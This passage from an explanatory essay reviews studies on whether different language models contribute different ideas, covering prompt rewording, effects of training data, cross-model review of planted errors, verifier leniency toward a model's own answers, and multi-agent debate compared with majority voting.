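A model may be able to produce an idea that it rarely mentions, so the user may not need a second model to get it. Kirsten and colleagues found that ten ordinary answers to a prompt contained only two to four different valid names on average. Asking for alternatives in follow-up messages produced many more, but making the answers more random helped little.

Schaeffer and colleagues tried rewording the request. In one version, they told the model that it was a poet known for startling imagery. In another, they told it to consider what most models would write and then do something different. The answers became much more varied by the embedding measures, but the effect on ideas was less clear. Among answers that the labelling model could classify, the most common idea's share fell from 48% to about 35%, but the share of answers it couldn't classify rose from 20%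 to around 40%. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, which could easily be due to chance.

The rewordings also increased the variation within each model's answers more than they increased the differences between models. On one of the three embedding measures, those differences didn't grow.

Follow-up requests are of limited use in the lift example. A user who asks for another way to speed up the lift may well get another motor, just as a user who asks for another physicist will get another physicist. The request has to allow a different formulation of the problem, and someone who has accepted the faulty framing may not word it that way.

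### What post-training might remove

Two companies' models differ in pretraining text, post-training and often size, so comparing their answers can't show which of these matters. Jiang and colleagues mention shared data and training on other models' output as possible causes of the similarity, but don't settle the question. Davey and colleagues found that the better a model translates into a language, the more it repeats itself in that language, relative to people. They speculate that the more varied models had lighter post-training, but they didn't change any model's training to test this.

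A 2024 study by Kirk and colleagues, cited by Schaeffer and colleagues, found that training a model on human preferences reduces the diversity of its output compared with training it on example answers alone. This result is about how post-training affects a single model, so it doesn't show whether two models with different pretraining become more alike when their developers tune them in the same way.

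Jiang and colleagues suggest how preference training could narrow the range of answers a model gives. Developers often use a *reward model*, a program that predicts how highly people would rate an answer. If people like two answers equally but the reward model scores one higher, training will favour that one. To test this, the researchers collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers. The reward models' scores matched the ratings less well among answers of similar quality. But we would expect some of that drop from any judge, because two sets of scores correlate less when the answers differ little in quality.

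A developer could instead reward a model for differing from other models. Rewarding low similarity alone could favor incoherent models, like the small ones in Davey and colleagues' study. The developer would also have to check that the unusual answers were good, which brings back the problem of recognizing good answers. Jiang and colleagues argue that changes to training could preserve variety without effort from users. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that the paper tests no such change.

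### Splitting the training data

Hodel and West (2025) deliberately varied the training data in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*. They were studying how models can gradually lose accuracy and range when they learn from text that other models wrote.

The researchers started with identical copies of a small pretrained model and a fixed amount of Wikipedia text. They divided the text at random into one, two, four or sixteen equal parts and trained one copy on each part. Each copy then wrote new text, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided equally among the copies to train them again. They repeated this cycle for ten rounds. After each round they measured *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts real text better.

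A single model trained on all the text did best at first, but it deteriorated quickly. The group of sixteen copies started worst, because each copy had seen only a sixteenth of the text, and then improved. Over the ten rounds, the group of four had the lowest average perplexity. With a larger model, the group of sixteen did best over the ten rounds.

The single model did better in the first round, so variety was worthwhile only if the models went on learning from each other's output. Someone who wants one good answer today is in the position of that first round. Splitting the data helped both by giving each copy text that it hadn't written itself and by reducing the amount of degraded text it trained on.

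The experiment provides little evidence about whether differently trained models propose different ideas. A random split gives every copy the same kind of text, so the copies differ by chance rather than by subject or outlook. They also shared their original pretraining. A low perplexity means that a model predicts Wikipedia well, but it doesn't show whether the model would propose anything that another copy would miss.

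Changing what a model reads when it answers may take fewer resources than changing its training. Wright and colleagues ran the same models with and without passages from a web search. The passages raised the effective number of claims by about 70%, and the gain was larger for countries where the search results were more varied. However, the study measured claims rather than formulations of a problem, and a search for "slow lift" may mostly return pages about motors.

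### Models from another time

A more drastic way to get a different outlook is to train a model on text from another period. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained a 7.24-billion-parameter model on text from before 1913. In post-training, they restricted its replies to vocabulary from the historical documents, so both stages of its training differ from a modern chatbot's.

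Other researchers have built series of models trained on text from different periods. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which introduces models trained on Polish text from before 1918, describes a series of twelve English models of the same size, with cutoffs between 2011 and 2022. They were built to test forecasts of events whose outcomes the models had not read about. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), a paper about a classical Chinese model, mentions small models trained on English text from five separate periods.

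Such series could help separate the effects of pretraining from later tuning. An experimenter could take two models of the same size from different periods, tune each in the same two ways, and give all four resulting models the same open-ended problems. If the ideas differed by period under both kinds of tuning, the pretraining text would be the likely cause. None of the comparisons of modern chatbots above uses this design.

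A model with an unusual outlook may still be too weak to express it usefully in writing, which it must do to propose a missing possibility. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models represent the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. Models trained only on historical text did best when the test measured the probability they assigned to the right answers, but they did worse than commercial models when they had to write answers themselves.

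Modern models were probably trained on the story about the slow lift and the mirrors, so in a test they could suggest mirrors from memory. A model trained only on text up to 1913 would have the advantage of not having seen the story, which one newspaper sets in the 1950s, so it would have to come up with mirrors independently. It might also suggest something that modern models rarely mention, such as an attendant who talks to the passengers.

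## Does review by a different model find what the first one missed?

If tenants complain about a slow lift, one model might write a report that considers only faster motors, and not mirrors to make the wait less boring. A second model might notice that the report is limited to speeding up the lift, even if it would never have suggested mirrors itself. Criticising finished work seems easier than producing it. If so, a developer could catch framing errors without finding a model that avoids them.

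When a developer gives one company's work to another company's model, up to four things change at once:

- The *context* changes, because the reviewer doesn't see the conversation that produced the work.
- The *model* changes, and with it the training behind its habits.
- The reviewer's *capability* may be higher or lower than the author's.
- The *information* may change, depending on whether the developer passes on the original request.

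Fresh-context review uses the same model in a new context, so it is the natural comparison for cross-model review. Context alone may matter a good deal, since Tsui found that models correct a planted mistake far more often when it appears in a user's message than in their own reply.

### 150 planted errors

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tried to separate these changes. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces in Korean: ten Python programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. In separate sessions, it then planted five errors in each piece. Models reviewed each piece three times under each of ten conditions, for a total of 900 sessions. The original model was the reviewer in four conditions. The other six used OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro or the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with and without the original request.

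Most reviews missed most of the errors. On average, a fresh-context review by the original model found 27% of them, and a GPT-5.4 review found 38% with the request and 40% without it. On F1, which also penalises false alarms, GPT-5.4's lead was small (32.3 against 28.6) and not statistically significant.

Pairs of reviews did better, and the mixed pair did best. In the main comparison, none of the reviewers saw the original request.

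| Reviews | Planted errors found |
| --- | --- |
| One fresh-context review | 56 of 150 (37.3%) |
| Two fresh-context reviews | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| One GPT-5.4 review | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
| One fresh-context review and one GPT-5.4 review | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |

The original model's first review found 56 errors. A second review by the same model found eight more, while a review by GPT-5.4 found 29 more. Together, the original model's review and GPT-5.4's found a larger share of the errors than two fresh-context reviews by the original model. The difference of 14 percentage points was statistically significant (95% interval 6.7 to 22.0).

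But GPT-5.4 may have been a better reviewer. It found as many errors in one review as the original model found in two. Comparing the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews is a fairer test of whether using different models matters. On the 29 pieces with no failed sessions, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76. The 4.1-percentage-point difference could easily be due to chance (interval −2.1 to 10.3).

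Song also measured the overlap between pairs of reviews, which is the percentage of errors found by at least one review that were found by both. Overlap averaged 52.2% for two fresh-context reviews and 59.3% for two GPT-5.4 reviews. Fresh-context reviews overlapped 46.1% with GPT-5.4 reviews and 36.5% with Gemini 2.5 Flash reviews. Different models therefore seem to find somewhat different errors. But Flash overlapped least with the original model partly because it found so few errors, so low overlap isn't always useful.

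The models also missed many of the same errors. In the main comparison, the original model and GPT-5.4 both missed 65 of the errors, compared with about 54 expected if their misses were independent (φ ≈ 0.31). Gemini 2.5 Pro, added as a third reviewer, found only two more.

These results need a lot of caution. The paper is a single-author preprint without formal peer review. Song excluded 14 failed sessions and a full run of self-reviews, because 92% of that run's findings appeared word for word in the script that had written the files. Nobody can check the remaining same-model records against raw output. The three fresh-context runs found 56, 37 and 29 errors, so single-run results are unstable. Still, every mixed pair of runs (44.7% to 56.7%) found more errors than any fresh-context pair (30.0% to 42.7%).

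A program matched findings to planted errors, partly by comparing keywords with a Korean answer key. In the main run, 20 of the 30 fresh-context reviews were in English, so the program may have missed some of the original model's correct findings. Song also repeated the comparison on published data from early-2024 models, where mixing models raised the share of faulty answers caught by only 0.5 points (interval −1.2 to 2.2). That data differs from the main run's in too many ways to confirm or refute the main result.

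A different model also raises its own false alarms. About 9% of the unmatched findings from cross-model reviewers seemed to reflect gaps in the reviewer's knowledge, and in most of these the reviewer claimed that a feature or tool didn't exist. A developer who trusts every criticism from a different model may therefore remove things that work.

### Errors on the page and things left out

Song's breakdown by type of error is the closest available evidence on omissions. The table covers four of the five types. In this comparison, the original model did not have the request, but the other three models did.

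| Planted error | Original model, fresh context | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong fact | 48% | 35% | 48% | 58% |
| Contradiction | 37% | 33% | 38% | 53% |
| Missing context | 13% | 9% | 9% | 26% |
| Missing functionality | 19% | 17% | 14% | 21% |

Every reviewer found wrong facts and contradictions much more often than omissions. GPT-5.4 found twice as much missing context as the original model did but only slightly more missing functionality, even though it could compare the work with the request. Song didn't test these differences for significance.

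Missing functionality should also be easier to notice than a missing frame. Every reviewer was asked whether anything was missing, and the gaps were planted in work that had been complete. The engineers' report on the lift never mentioned mirrors, and its readers have no particular reason to look for them. If reviewers miss about four out of five planted gaps, they probably miss framing errors at least as often, though this is an inference.

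The scoring may exaggerate the difference between errors and omissions. The matching program credited any finding that named the right line, but an omission has no obvious line. A reviewer who correctly noticed that a program couldn't handle empty files might have attached the comment to a different line from the one in the answer key, and credit would then have depended mostly on matching keywords.

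### Should the reviewer see the brief?

Suppose a building's owner asks for a report on how to shorten the wait for the lift. A reviewer who sees the request can check whether the report answers it, and a good report on the lift's motors would pass that check. A reviewer who sees only the report might ask why anyone wants a shorter wait. Withholding the request could keep the reviewer from adopting the owner's framing, but it also hides what the owner needs.

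In Song's experiment, withholding the request made little overall difference:

| Reviewer | F1 with request | F1 without request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.3 | 32.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.8 | 29.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.0 | 27.0 |

Song didn't test these changes for significance either, and Flash's gain shrinks from 3.0 to 0.9 points if failed sessions count as finding nothing. The changes also differed greatly between kinds of work. Without the request, GPT-5.4's score fell from 37.2 to 29.8 on programs but rose from 15.4 to 25.8 on presentation scripts. Perhaps a request for a program specifies more of what a reviewer has to check, but there were ten pieces of each kind, so the pattern could be noise.

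Even a clear result wouldn't have shown whether reviewers inherit a faulty framing, because the requests were ordinary and the errors entered the work afterwards.

A developer can also assign the reviewer a role. In a small side study, Song had three models from different families audit two software libraries as an attacker, a defender and an architect. Findings differed more between models than between roles. One model's findings in two different roles overlapped by 22.8% on average, while two models' findings in the same role overlapped by 15.2%. The models overlapped least as architects, the role concerned with overall design. Nobody checked whether the findings were real defects, so some of the added variety may be mistakes.

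### Reviewers from other families

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger comparison, with 37 open models and nine sets of questions. A solver model answered a question, and a verifier model judged whether the answer was correct. The verifier was the same model as the solver, another model from its family, or a model from a different family.

The main measure, *verifier gain*, is the share of accepted answers that are correct, minus the share of all the solver's answers that are correct. Suppose a solver gets 60 of 100 questions right. If a verifier accepts 54 of the 60 right answers and 24 of the 40 wrong ones, 69% of the 78 accepted answers are right, so the gain is 9 points. If it accepts 36 of the wrong answers instead, 60% of the accepted answers are right and the gain is zero. A verifier that accepts almost every answer therefore has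 a gain close to zero, even though it rarely rejects a right one.

On average, models gained least from verifying their own answers and most from verification by a model from another family. Self-verification gave almost no gain for the strongest reasoning models in the study, Qwen3 and the DeepSeek models. These models may already have done most of the checking they could while writing their solutions. Phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

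Lu and colleagues then measured how similar two models' solutions were, using 12 of the smaller models. The more similar the solutions, the more often the verifier accepted wrong answers. Among the 108 pairings across families, gain fell as similarity rose. This agrees with Littlewood and Miller's point that a second method helps most when the inputs that are hard for it differ from those that are hard for the first.

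However, the solvers' capability could explain part of the advantage. A solver that gets 90% of questions right leaves at most 10 points to gain, while one that gets 40% right leaves up to 60. A strong model checking its own answers is checking a strong solver, but the cross-family averages pair the same verifier with many weaker solvers, which make more errors and perhaps more obvious ones. Comparing solvers of equal accuracy would better test whether unfamiliar training helps.

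Lu and colleagues count the base and post-trained versions of one model as different families. Their DeepSeek models are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further, so "family" doesn't mean "company" here either.

Verification also helped more on Sudoku, logic puzzles and school mathematics than on questions that depend on factual knowledge. A reviewer can check a completed Sudoku grid against the rules without being able to solve the puzzle, but checking a fact takes much the same knowledge as supplying it. The lift problem seems closer to the factual questions, because a reviewer needs to know something about waiting and boredom to see that the motor is the wrong answer.

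### Why models accept their own errors

A lenient verifier might accept other models' mistakes as well as its own. Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verification Mirage* with six small open models that answer questions about medical images. They collected 20,394 wrong answers from the six models and had every model judge all of them in a fresh context, without telling it which model had written each one.

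All six models accepted their own wrong answers more often than other models' wrong answers. After adjusting for how lenient each verifier was and how persuasive each model's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high when the verifier had produced it. At those ratios, a verifier that accepts another model's wrong answer 60% of the time would accept its own 78% to 93% of the time. A fresh context evidently doesn't remove models' leniency toward their own errors.

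One possible explanation is that models recognise and prefer their own style. If so, they should favour their own correct answers just as strongly as their own wrong ones. Jin and colleagues tested this with 1,200 answers, half of them right. On average, the models accepted their own correct answers 10.5 points more often than other models' correct answers, and their own wrong answers 17.6 points more often than other models' wrong answers. A general preference for their own text could account for much of the effect, but probably not all. The 7.1-point difference between the two gaps is statistically significant for the six models together (interval 2.2 to 12.0). For individual models, the difference ranged from −7 to +26 points, and none was significant after correction for testing six models.

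A simpler explanation for the rest is that a verifier solves the problem again and makes the same mistake. The researchers took 1,503 wrong answers and asked the models that gave them to solve the problems again without seeing those answers. The models repeated the error or gave an answer compatible with it in 76% of cases, and reached the right answer in 8%.

If this is the main cause, a different model helps only when it wouldn't have made the mistake itself. A second model that also mistakes the altered ant puzzle for the famous one will presumably approve the answer 3/4 as readily as the first model does. The error correlations measured on plain question-answering would then matter for review too.

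### A stronger reviewer

The value of a different viewpoint also depends on whether the reviewer can follow the work. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 200 solutions to recent olympiad mathematics problems, written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Human experts spent more than 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps and found 780 of them wrong. Twenty-nine models then marked the same steps. The table shows six of them, all of which now have successors.

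| Reviewer | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 94% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88% | 79% |
| o3 | 95% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 98% | 44% |
| GPT-4.1 | 98% | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98% | 10% |

The weaker reviewers failed by approving nearly everything. Llama 3.3 caught one wrong step in ten, even though it comes from a different company than all three models that wrote the reasoning. The stronger reviewers' results may be inflated, because every step that depended on an earlier mistake also counted as wrong, so a reviewer that noticed one early error could get credit for many steps.

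In these results, a difference in difficulty could easily be mistaken for a model's leniency towards its own work. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the smallest share of errors in its own solutions, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so Gemini's errors may have been harder to spot. Jin and colleagues avoided this problem by having every model judge the same wrong answers.

Pandit and colleagues found that a majority vote over up to 16 quick reviews by OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20B scored about the same as a single quick review. The extra reviews may still have found errors that the first one missed, because a majority vote discards any error that only one review notices. Letting the model reason for longer raised its score from 59.7 to 70.9 out of 100.

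### When the alternative is not on the page

Some of the olympiad solutions contain errors of omission. Pandit and colleagues describe a proof by Claude Sonnet 4 that splits a number into a whole part and a remainder, then deals with odd whole parts but omits a case where the whole part is even. The human experts noticed the missing case, but the open model Seed-OSS-36B approved the step.

When a proof leaves out a case, there is no wrong line to mark, so the marking instructions had the experts mark the final step instead. The published scores combine these omissions with other errors, so they don't show how often the reviewers noticed a missing case.

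Still, a careful reader can work out that the proof is incomplete. The proof is meant to cover every number of a certain kind, so the reader can list the possible cases and check whether each one appears. Someone reviewing a program can compare it with the request or with what such programs normally do. In both cases, the reviewer can use the text or a familiar standard to infer what is missing.

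The engineers' report on the lift gives no clue that anything is missing. Its stated aim is to compare ways of shortening the wait, and it may cover them all. A reviewer would have to think of the tenants' boredom without help from the report, which is the same step needed to propose a new answer. A model that rarely mentions mirrors when asked about a slow lift is therefore unlikely to mention them when reviewing a report about motors.

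Review becomes easier once a rival answer is available. Jin and colleagues built a method on this idea, called MirageCheck, which rechecks answers that a model has accepted:

1. The model answers the question again without seeing the accepted answer.
2. If the two answers differ, the model writes a neutral question about what in the image would decide between them.
3. In a fresh session, the model answers that question from the image alone, without seeing either answer.
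4. The model then decides which of the two unlabelled answers this observation supports, and withdraws its approval if the observation doesn't support the accepted one.

With this method, the models accepted 39.5% of wrong answers on average, compared with 58.9% under the next-best method tested. But they also rejected more correct answers, so the average of their accuracies on right and wrong answers rose only from 57.8% to 61.2%. Guessing would give 50%.

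MirageCheck gets its rival answer from the same model, which usually repeats its mistake when it starts afresh. A different model might offer a different answer more often, but Jin and colleagues deliberately used only one model, so they didn't test this. In the lift example, a developer could ask a second model for its own solution before showing it the engineers' report. If it suggested mirrors, a reviewer could look for evidence that favours one proposal over the other, such as whether tenants complain less on floors where they have something to look at.

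## Do models that debate reach answers none of them held alone?

In a debate, each model answers the question before it reads the others' answers, so it can weigh its own idea against theirs, just as a reviewer who has already thought of mirrors can weigh them against the motor in the engineers' report. The discussion might also combine partial ideas, as the senior engineer and the psychologist did to get from fresh paint to mirrors.

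### Round by round

Most debate experiments follow roughly the same steps:

1. Several *agents*, which may be different models or copies of one model, answer the same question separately and give their reasoning.
2. Each agent then gets the question again, along with the others' latest answers and reasoning, and writes a new answer.
3. The agents repeat step 2 for a fixed number of rounds, usually between two and five.
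4. A program counts the final answers, and the most common one wins.

Some versions of debate limit which agents read each other's answers. In a sparse debate, each agent reads the answers of only a few others, and in a centralised debate, a single agent reads all the answers and writes the update.

Every version of debate ends in a vote, so it can beat a single model even if the discussion adds nothing. To isolate the effect of the discussion, an experimenter has to compare the final vote with a vote on the answers from step 1. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) made this comparison in *Debate or Vote*, using five copies of a small model on seven sets of questions.

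| Model | One copy | Best version of debate | Vote without debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 72% | 74% | 77% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 70% | 72% |

Voting alone produces the whole gain over a single copy, and it takes less compute than debate. Qwen scores lower with debate than with voting only because of one set of simple sums, where voting scored 99% and debate 76%. Without those sums, both methods score about 73%. Llama still scores about two points lower with debate.

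### Why talking may change nothing on average

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a mathematical model. Each agent gives every possible answer a weight and picks its answer at random in proportion to the weights. When it sees a peer's answer, it adds one to that answer's weight.

Suppose an agent gives the right answer a weight of 2 and the only wrong answer a weight of 1, so its belief in the right answer is 2/3. It then hears from one peer with the same belief:

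- With probability 2/3, the peer gives the right answer. The weights become 3 and 1, and the agent's belief rises to 3/4.
- With probability 1/3, the peer gives the wrong answer. The weights become 2 and 2, and the belief falls to 1/2.

The expected belief is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2, which is 2/3 again. The theorem extends this to any number of answers, agents and rounds, provided that the peers' average belief equals the agent's own. Any single debate can still drift towards or away from the right answer. Mathematicians call a process like this, whose expected next value is always its current value, a *martingale*.

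Discussion can make a panel's majority vote less accurate even when the agents' average belief stays the same. Suppose three agents each start with a weight of 2 on the right answer and 1 on the wrong one, so each is right two thirds of the time. A vote on their first answers is right 74.1% of the time. Each agent then adds 1 to an answer's weight for every agent that gave it, including itself, and answers again. Each is still right two thirds of the time on average, but the vote is now right only 72.4% of the time, because agents that have read the same answers tend to be wrong together.

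The model leaves out the arguments, which are what people usually value in a debate. Its agents count answers and ignore reasons, so a sound proof has no more influence than a guess. The theorem therefore describes what happens when agents can't tell good reasons from bad ones. The five copies' average accuracy stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts, but it would also have stayed flat if good and misleading arguments had cancelled out.

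### Tipping the balance

The expected belief stays the same only because the agent gives right and wrong answers equal weight. In the table, the agent again starts with weights of 2 and 1 and hears one answer.

| Change to the example | Expected belief afterwards |
| --- | --- |
| None | 66.7% |
| The peer is right 90% of the time | 72.5% |
| The peer is right 40% of the time | 60.0% |
| A right answer adds 2 and a wrong one adds 1 | 70.0% |
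| Every answer adds 2 | 66.7% |
| A right answer adds 1 and a wrong one adds 2 | 63.3% |

A more accurate peer helps the agent, but the peer does worse. If the 90% peer starts with the same total weight and receives the agent's answer in return, its expected belief falls from 90% to 84.2%, exactly as much as the agent's rises. Choi and colleagues prove more generally that a measure of the whole group's belief stays constant in expectation, even when the agents differ.

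Right answers are more persuasive if agents state more confidence when they are right, or if they can recognize a sound argument for themselves. The last three rows could describe either effect. An agent that always sounds sure produces the fifth row, where debate brings no gain.

Choi and colleagues tested how much debate would improve if agents could always recognize a right answer. They used the answer key to freeze an agent's answer once it was right, which raised the score of a five-round debate from 71% to 83%. Some of that gain is luck, because an agent that keeps changing its answer to a multiple-choice question will eventually land on the right option and be frozen there. When they instead nudged agents towards the panel's most common answer, without using the key, the score of a two-round debate rose from 73.3% to about 76%, still slightly below the plain vote.

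Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, change ordinary debate in two ways. They sample more answers than the panel needs and start the debate with a set that has as many different answers as possible, so that a right one is more likely to be present. They also train the models to report confidence that matches their accuracy and to consider the confidence others report. They say these methods beat both ordinary debate and voting on six sets of questions.

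The proof that variety helps assumes that starting a debate with more distinct answers never makes it less likely to succeed. That assumption can fail when most of the sampled answers are right. If eight of ten are right, a panel of three chosen for variety will contain only one right answer, so the right answer loses its majority.

Hu and colleagues offer another theory, in which debate can beat voting. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) reports that this theory requires at least one agent to start with a response that fits the true solution better than any alternative. The theory therefore assumes that somebody has already proposed the right answer. It doesn't contradict Choi and colleagues' theorem, because it also assumes that agents treat one another's responses as evidence of differing quality.

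Yoa and colleagues use this condition to save money. One leading model answers alone, and the system consults others only if the probabilities behind that answer indicate low confidence. That seems sensible for hard calculations, but a model that frames a problem wrongly may still answer with high confidence. The models that gave 3/4 for the altered ant puzzle may have been too confident for the system to consult others.

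### Borrowed ability

Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Borrowed Strength, Imported Risk*, tested how much real panels gain from including a different model. Each mixed panel had two copies of one model, the *receivers*, and one other model, the *peer*. The researchers compared the receivers' improvement with that of three copies of the receivers' model debating each other, to exclude any improvement the receivers would have made without the peer.

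The researchers tested nine pairings on school and competition mathematics, with models ranging from Llama 1B to GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. After one exchange, the receiving models gained an average of 9.58 percentage points in the six pairings where the peer was more accurate, and 0.49 points in the other three. The largest gain was 28.2 points, for Llama 3.1 70B (44% correct alone) when paired with OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B (80%). Several pairings share models and questions, so they are not nine independent tests.

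A less accurate peer can still know things that the receivers don't. In a separate experiment, two copies of Google's Gemma 3 12B debated 300 multi-step factual questions with Qwen2.5 7B, which was 10.8 points less accurate. There were two opposing flows:

- In 10.7% of cases, a Gemma copy was wrong and Qwen was right. Gemma then became right 62.5% of the time, a gain of 6.7 points.
- In 21.8% of cases, a Gemma copy was right and Qwen was wrong. Gemma then became wrong 23.7% of the time, a loss of 5.2 points.

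The net gain over three copies of Gemma was 1.17 points, which could easily be due to chance. Gemma was much more likely to follow Qwen when Qwen was right, so it had some ability to identify a correction, but it had twice as many chances to be misled.

### Advantage times reception

The *reception rate* is how often a model that was wrong becomes right after seeing a peer's correct answer. In the nine pairings, it ranged from 15% to 83%. Nilayam and colleagues found that the receivers' gain was close to a simple product:

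gain ≈ constant × peer's advantage in accuracy × reception rate

The advantage counts as zero if the peer is less accurate. For Llama 70B and GPT-OSS, an advantage of 36.0 points multiplied by a reception rate of 71% gives 25.6. From this, the fitted line predicts a gain of about 28 points, very close to the actual gain. Across the nine pairings, the formula accounts for 99.5% of the variation in gains, compared with 77.6% for the advantage alone.

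This close fit is partly built in, as the researchers acknowledge. Suppose a receiver gets 60 of 100 questions right, and the peer gets 80 right, including all of those 60. The peer's advantage is 20 points, from the 20 questions on which it can correct the receiver. If the receiver corrects its answers to 15 of them, its reception rate is 75%, and multiplying that by the peer's advantage gives 15 points. But the receiver's score also rises by 15 points, unless it changes other answers too. The reception rate and the gain it is supposed to explain are both calculated from the same revised answers.

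Reception also improves the fit less than the two percentages suggest, because most of the difference between them comes from one pairing of very small models, tested on only 100 questions. Without that pairing, the advantage alone accounts for 99.3% of the variation.

Two further pairings are a better test of the formula, because the researchers didn't refit it. They used Qwen2.5 7B as the receiver and either Gemma or GPT-OSS as the peer. They predicted the gain from one peer using the reception rate measured with the other.

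| Peer | Peer's advantage | Reception rate | Predicted gain | Actual gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 12B | 9.1 points | 62% | 6.6 points | 7.9 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 21.5 points | 60% | 15.1 points | 16.9 points |

Both predictions were fairly accurate but slightly low. Since Qwen's reception rate hardly changed between peers, the test mainly confirms that a larger advantage brings a larger gain. The test covers one receiver and one kind of mathematics.

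### Can a panel beat its best member?

If debate only passes ability from stronger models to weaker ones, a panel's majority vote should score no higher than its strongest member. Nilayam and colleagues had full comparisons for five panels. Each figure below is the best score from any round, and "peer with its own copies" means a panel made up only of copies of the peer model.

| Receivers and peer | Peer with its own copies | Peer in mixed panel | Mixed panel's majority |
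| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two Llama 70B, one GPT-OSS | 81.1% | 80.4% | 72.8% |
| Two GPT-4.1, one GPT-OSS | 80.8% | 81.4% | 81.4% |
| Two GPT-4.1, one Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.6% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| Two Gemini 2.5 Flash, one GPT-4.1 | 75.9% | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| Two Llama 1B, one Gemma 2B | 61.0% | 61.0% | 48.0% |

The majority never beat the peer's best score in the mixed panel, which fits the idea that it borrowed the peer's ability. That score is hard to beat, though, because the peer also improves through the discussion. GPT-4.1, for example, scored 75.9% with copies of itself and 82.7% with two copies of Gemini.

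The second column is a fairer standard for a developer deciding whether to mix models, because a panel of copies makes the same number of calls as a mixed panel. Mixed panels did slightly better than panels of copies when the models were about equally strong. GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS beat a panel of GPT-OSS by 0.6 points, and the two mixtures of GPT-4.1 and Gemini beat a panel of Gemini by 0.9 and 1.1 points. These leads come from only a handful of answers, and the researchers picked the best round after seeing the results. When one model was much stronger, the developer would have done better using that model alone.

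Methods that make the same number of calls can still differ in price, because models differ in what they charge and how much they write. Nilayam and colleagues also counted tokens, and found that a five-round debate used 41 to 87 times as many as one answer from the peer. Even in the debate's best round, the majority answer beat that single answer in only three of nine pairings. They didn't test using the same budget to buy dozens of answers from the stronger model and take a vote.

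Other studies also give mixed panels some support. Nilayam and colleagues cite a broad comparison by Zhang and others, which found that debate often does worse than simpler methods but that mixing models is a relatively dependable improvement. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025) uses logic puzzles in which some characters always tell the truth, some always lie and some do either. The agents discuss one character at a time and can revise their answers after each discussion. The paper reports that the agents' own reasoning ability and the variety among them mattered most, and that effective teams sometimes overturned a wrong consensus.

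The study's design could explain part of the benefit it found from using different models. When a team couldn't agree on a character's role, a stronger model such as GPT-5 broke the tie. Three different models would probably split three ways more often than three copies of one model, so they would get the stronger model's help more often.

### When every starting answer is wrong

Totals can hide correct answers that no member had at the start, because a panel may gain a few of these while losing many correct answers it already had. Nilayam and colleagues therefore counted individual cases after the last round. The middle columns show how often no member was right at the start, and how often the majority in those cases was right at the end.

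| Receivers and peer | Nobody right at start | Nobody right at start, majority right at end | Somebody right at start, majority wrong at end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two Llama 70B, one GPT-OSS | 17.5% | 2.6% | 13.4% |
| Two GPT-4.1, one GPT-OSS | 12.8% | 1.7% | 7.5% |
| Two GPT-4.1, one Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.8% | 1.9% | 6.9% |
| Two Gemini 2.5 Flash, one GPT-4.1 | 12.6% | 2.0% | 8.3% |
| Two Llama 1B, one Gemma 2B | 29.0% | 1.0% | 30.0% |

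In 1% to 2.6% of all cases, panels reached a right answer that no member had started with. The four panels of larger models did so in about one in seven of the cases where every member started out wrong. Every panel lost more right answers than it gained this way, by ratios ranging from 3.6 to 1 to 30 to 1.

These cases show that debate can produce answers no member started with, but they don't prove that the members worked those answers out together. Each agent attempts the question several times, and a second attempt sometimes succeeds where the first failed. This happens even in Choi and colleagues' model, which has no arguments. Three agents with weights of 2 and 1 all start wrong 3.7% of the time, and in about a quarter of those cases, or about 1% of all cases, the majority is right one round later by chance alone.

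Copies of a single model can also reach answers that none of them held alone. At least one of three Gemma copies started with the right answer on 47.3% of the 300 factual questions. After one exchange, their majority answer was right on 48.3%. So on at least three questions, the majority reached the right answer even though no copy had started with it.

To show joint discovery, an experimenter would need to find more cases where a panel reaches an answer no member held alone in mixed panels than in panels of copies on the same questions. They would also have to read the transcripts to check whether the final answer combined steps from different models. Even then, a panel might only have corrected calculation errors. Nobody has sorted these cases into framing errors and execution errors.

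### Losing right answers

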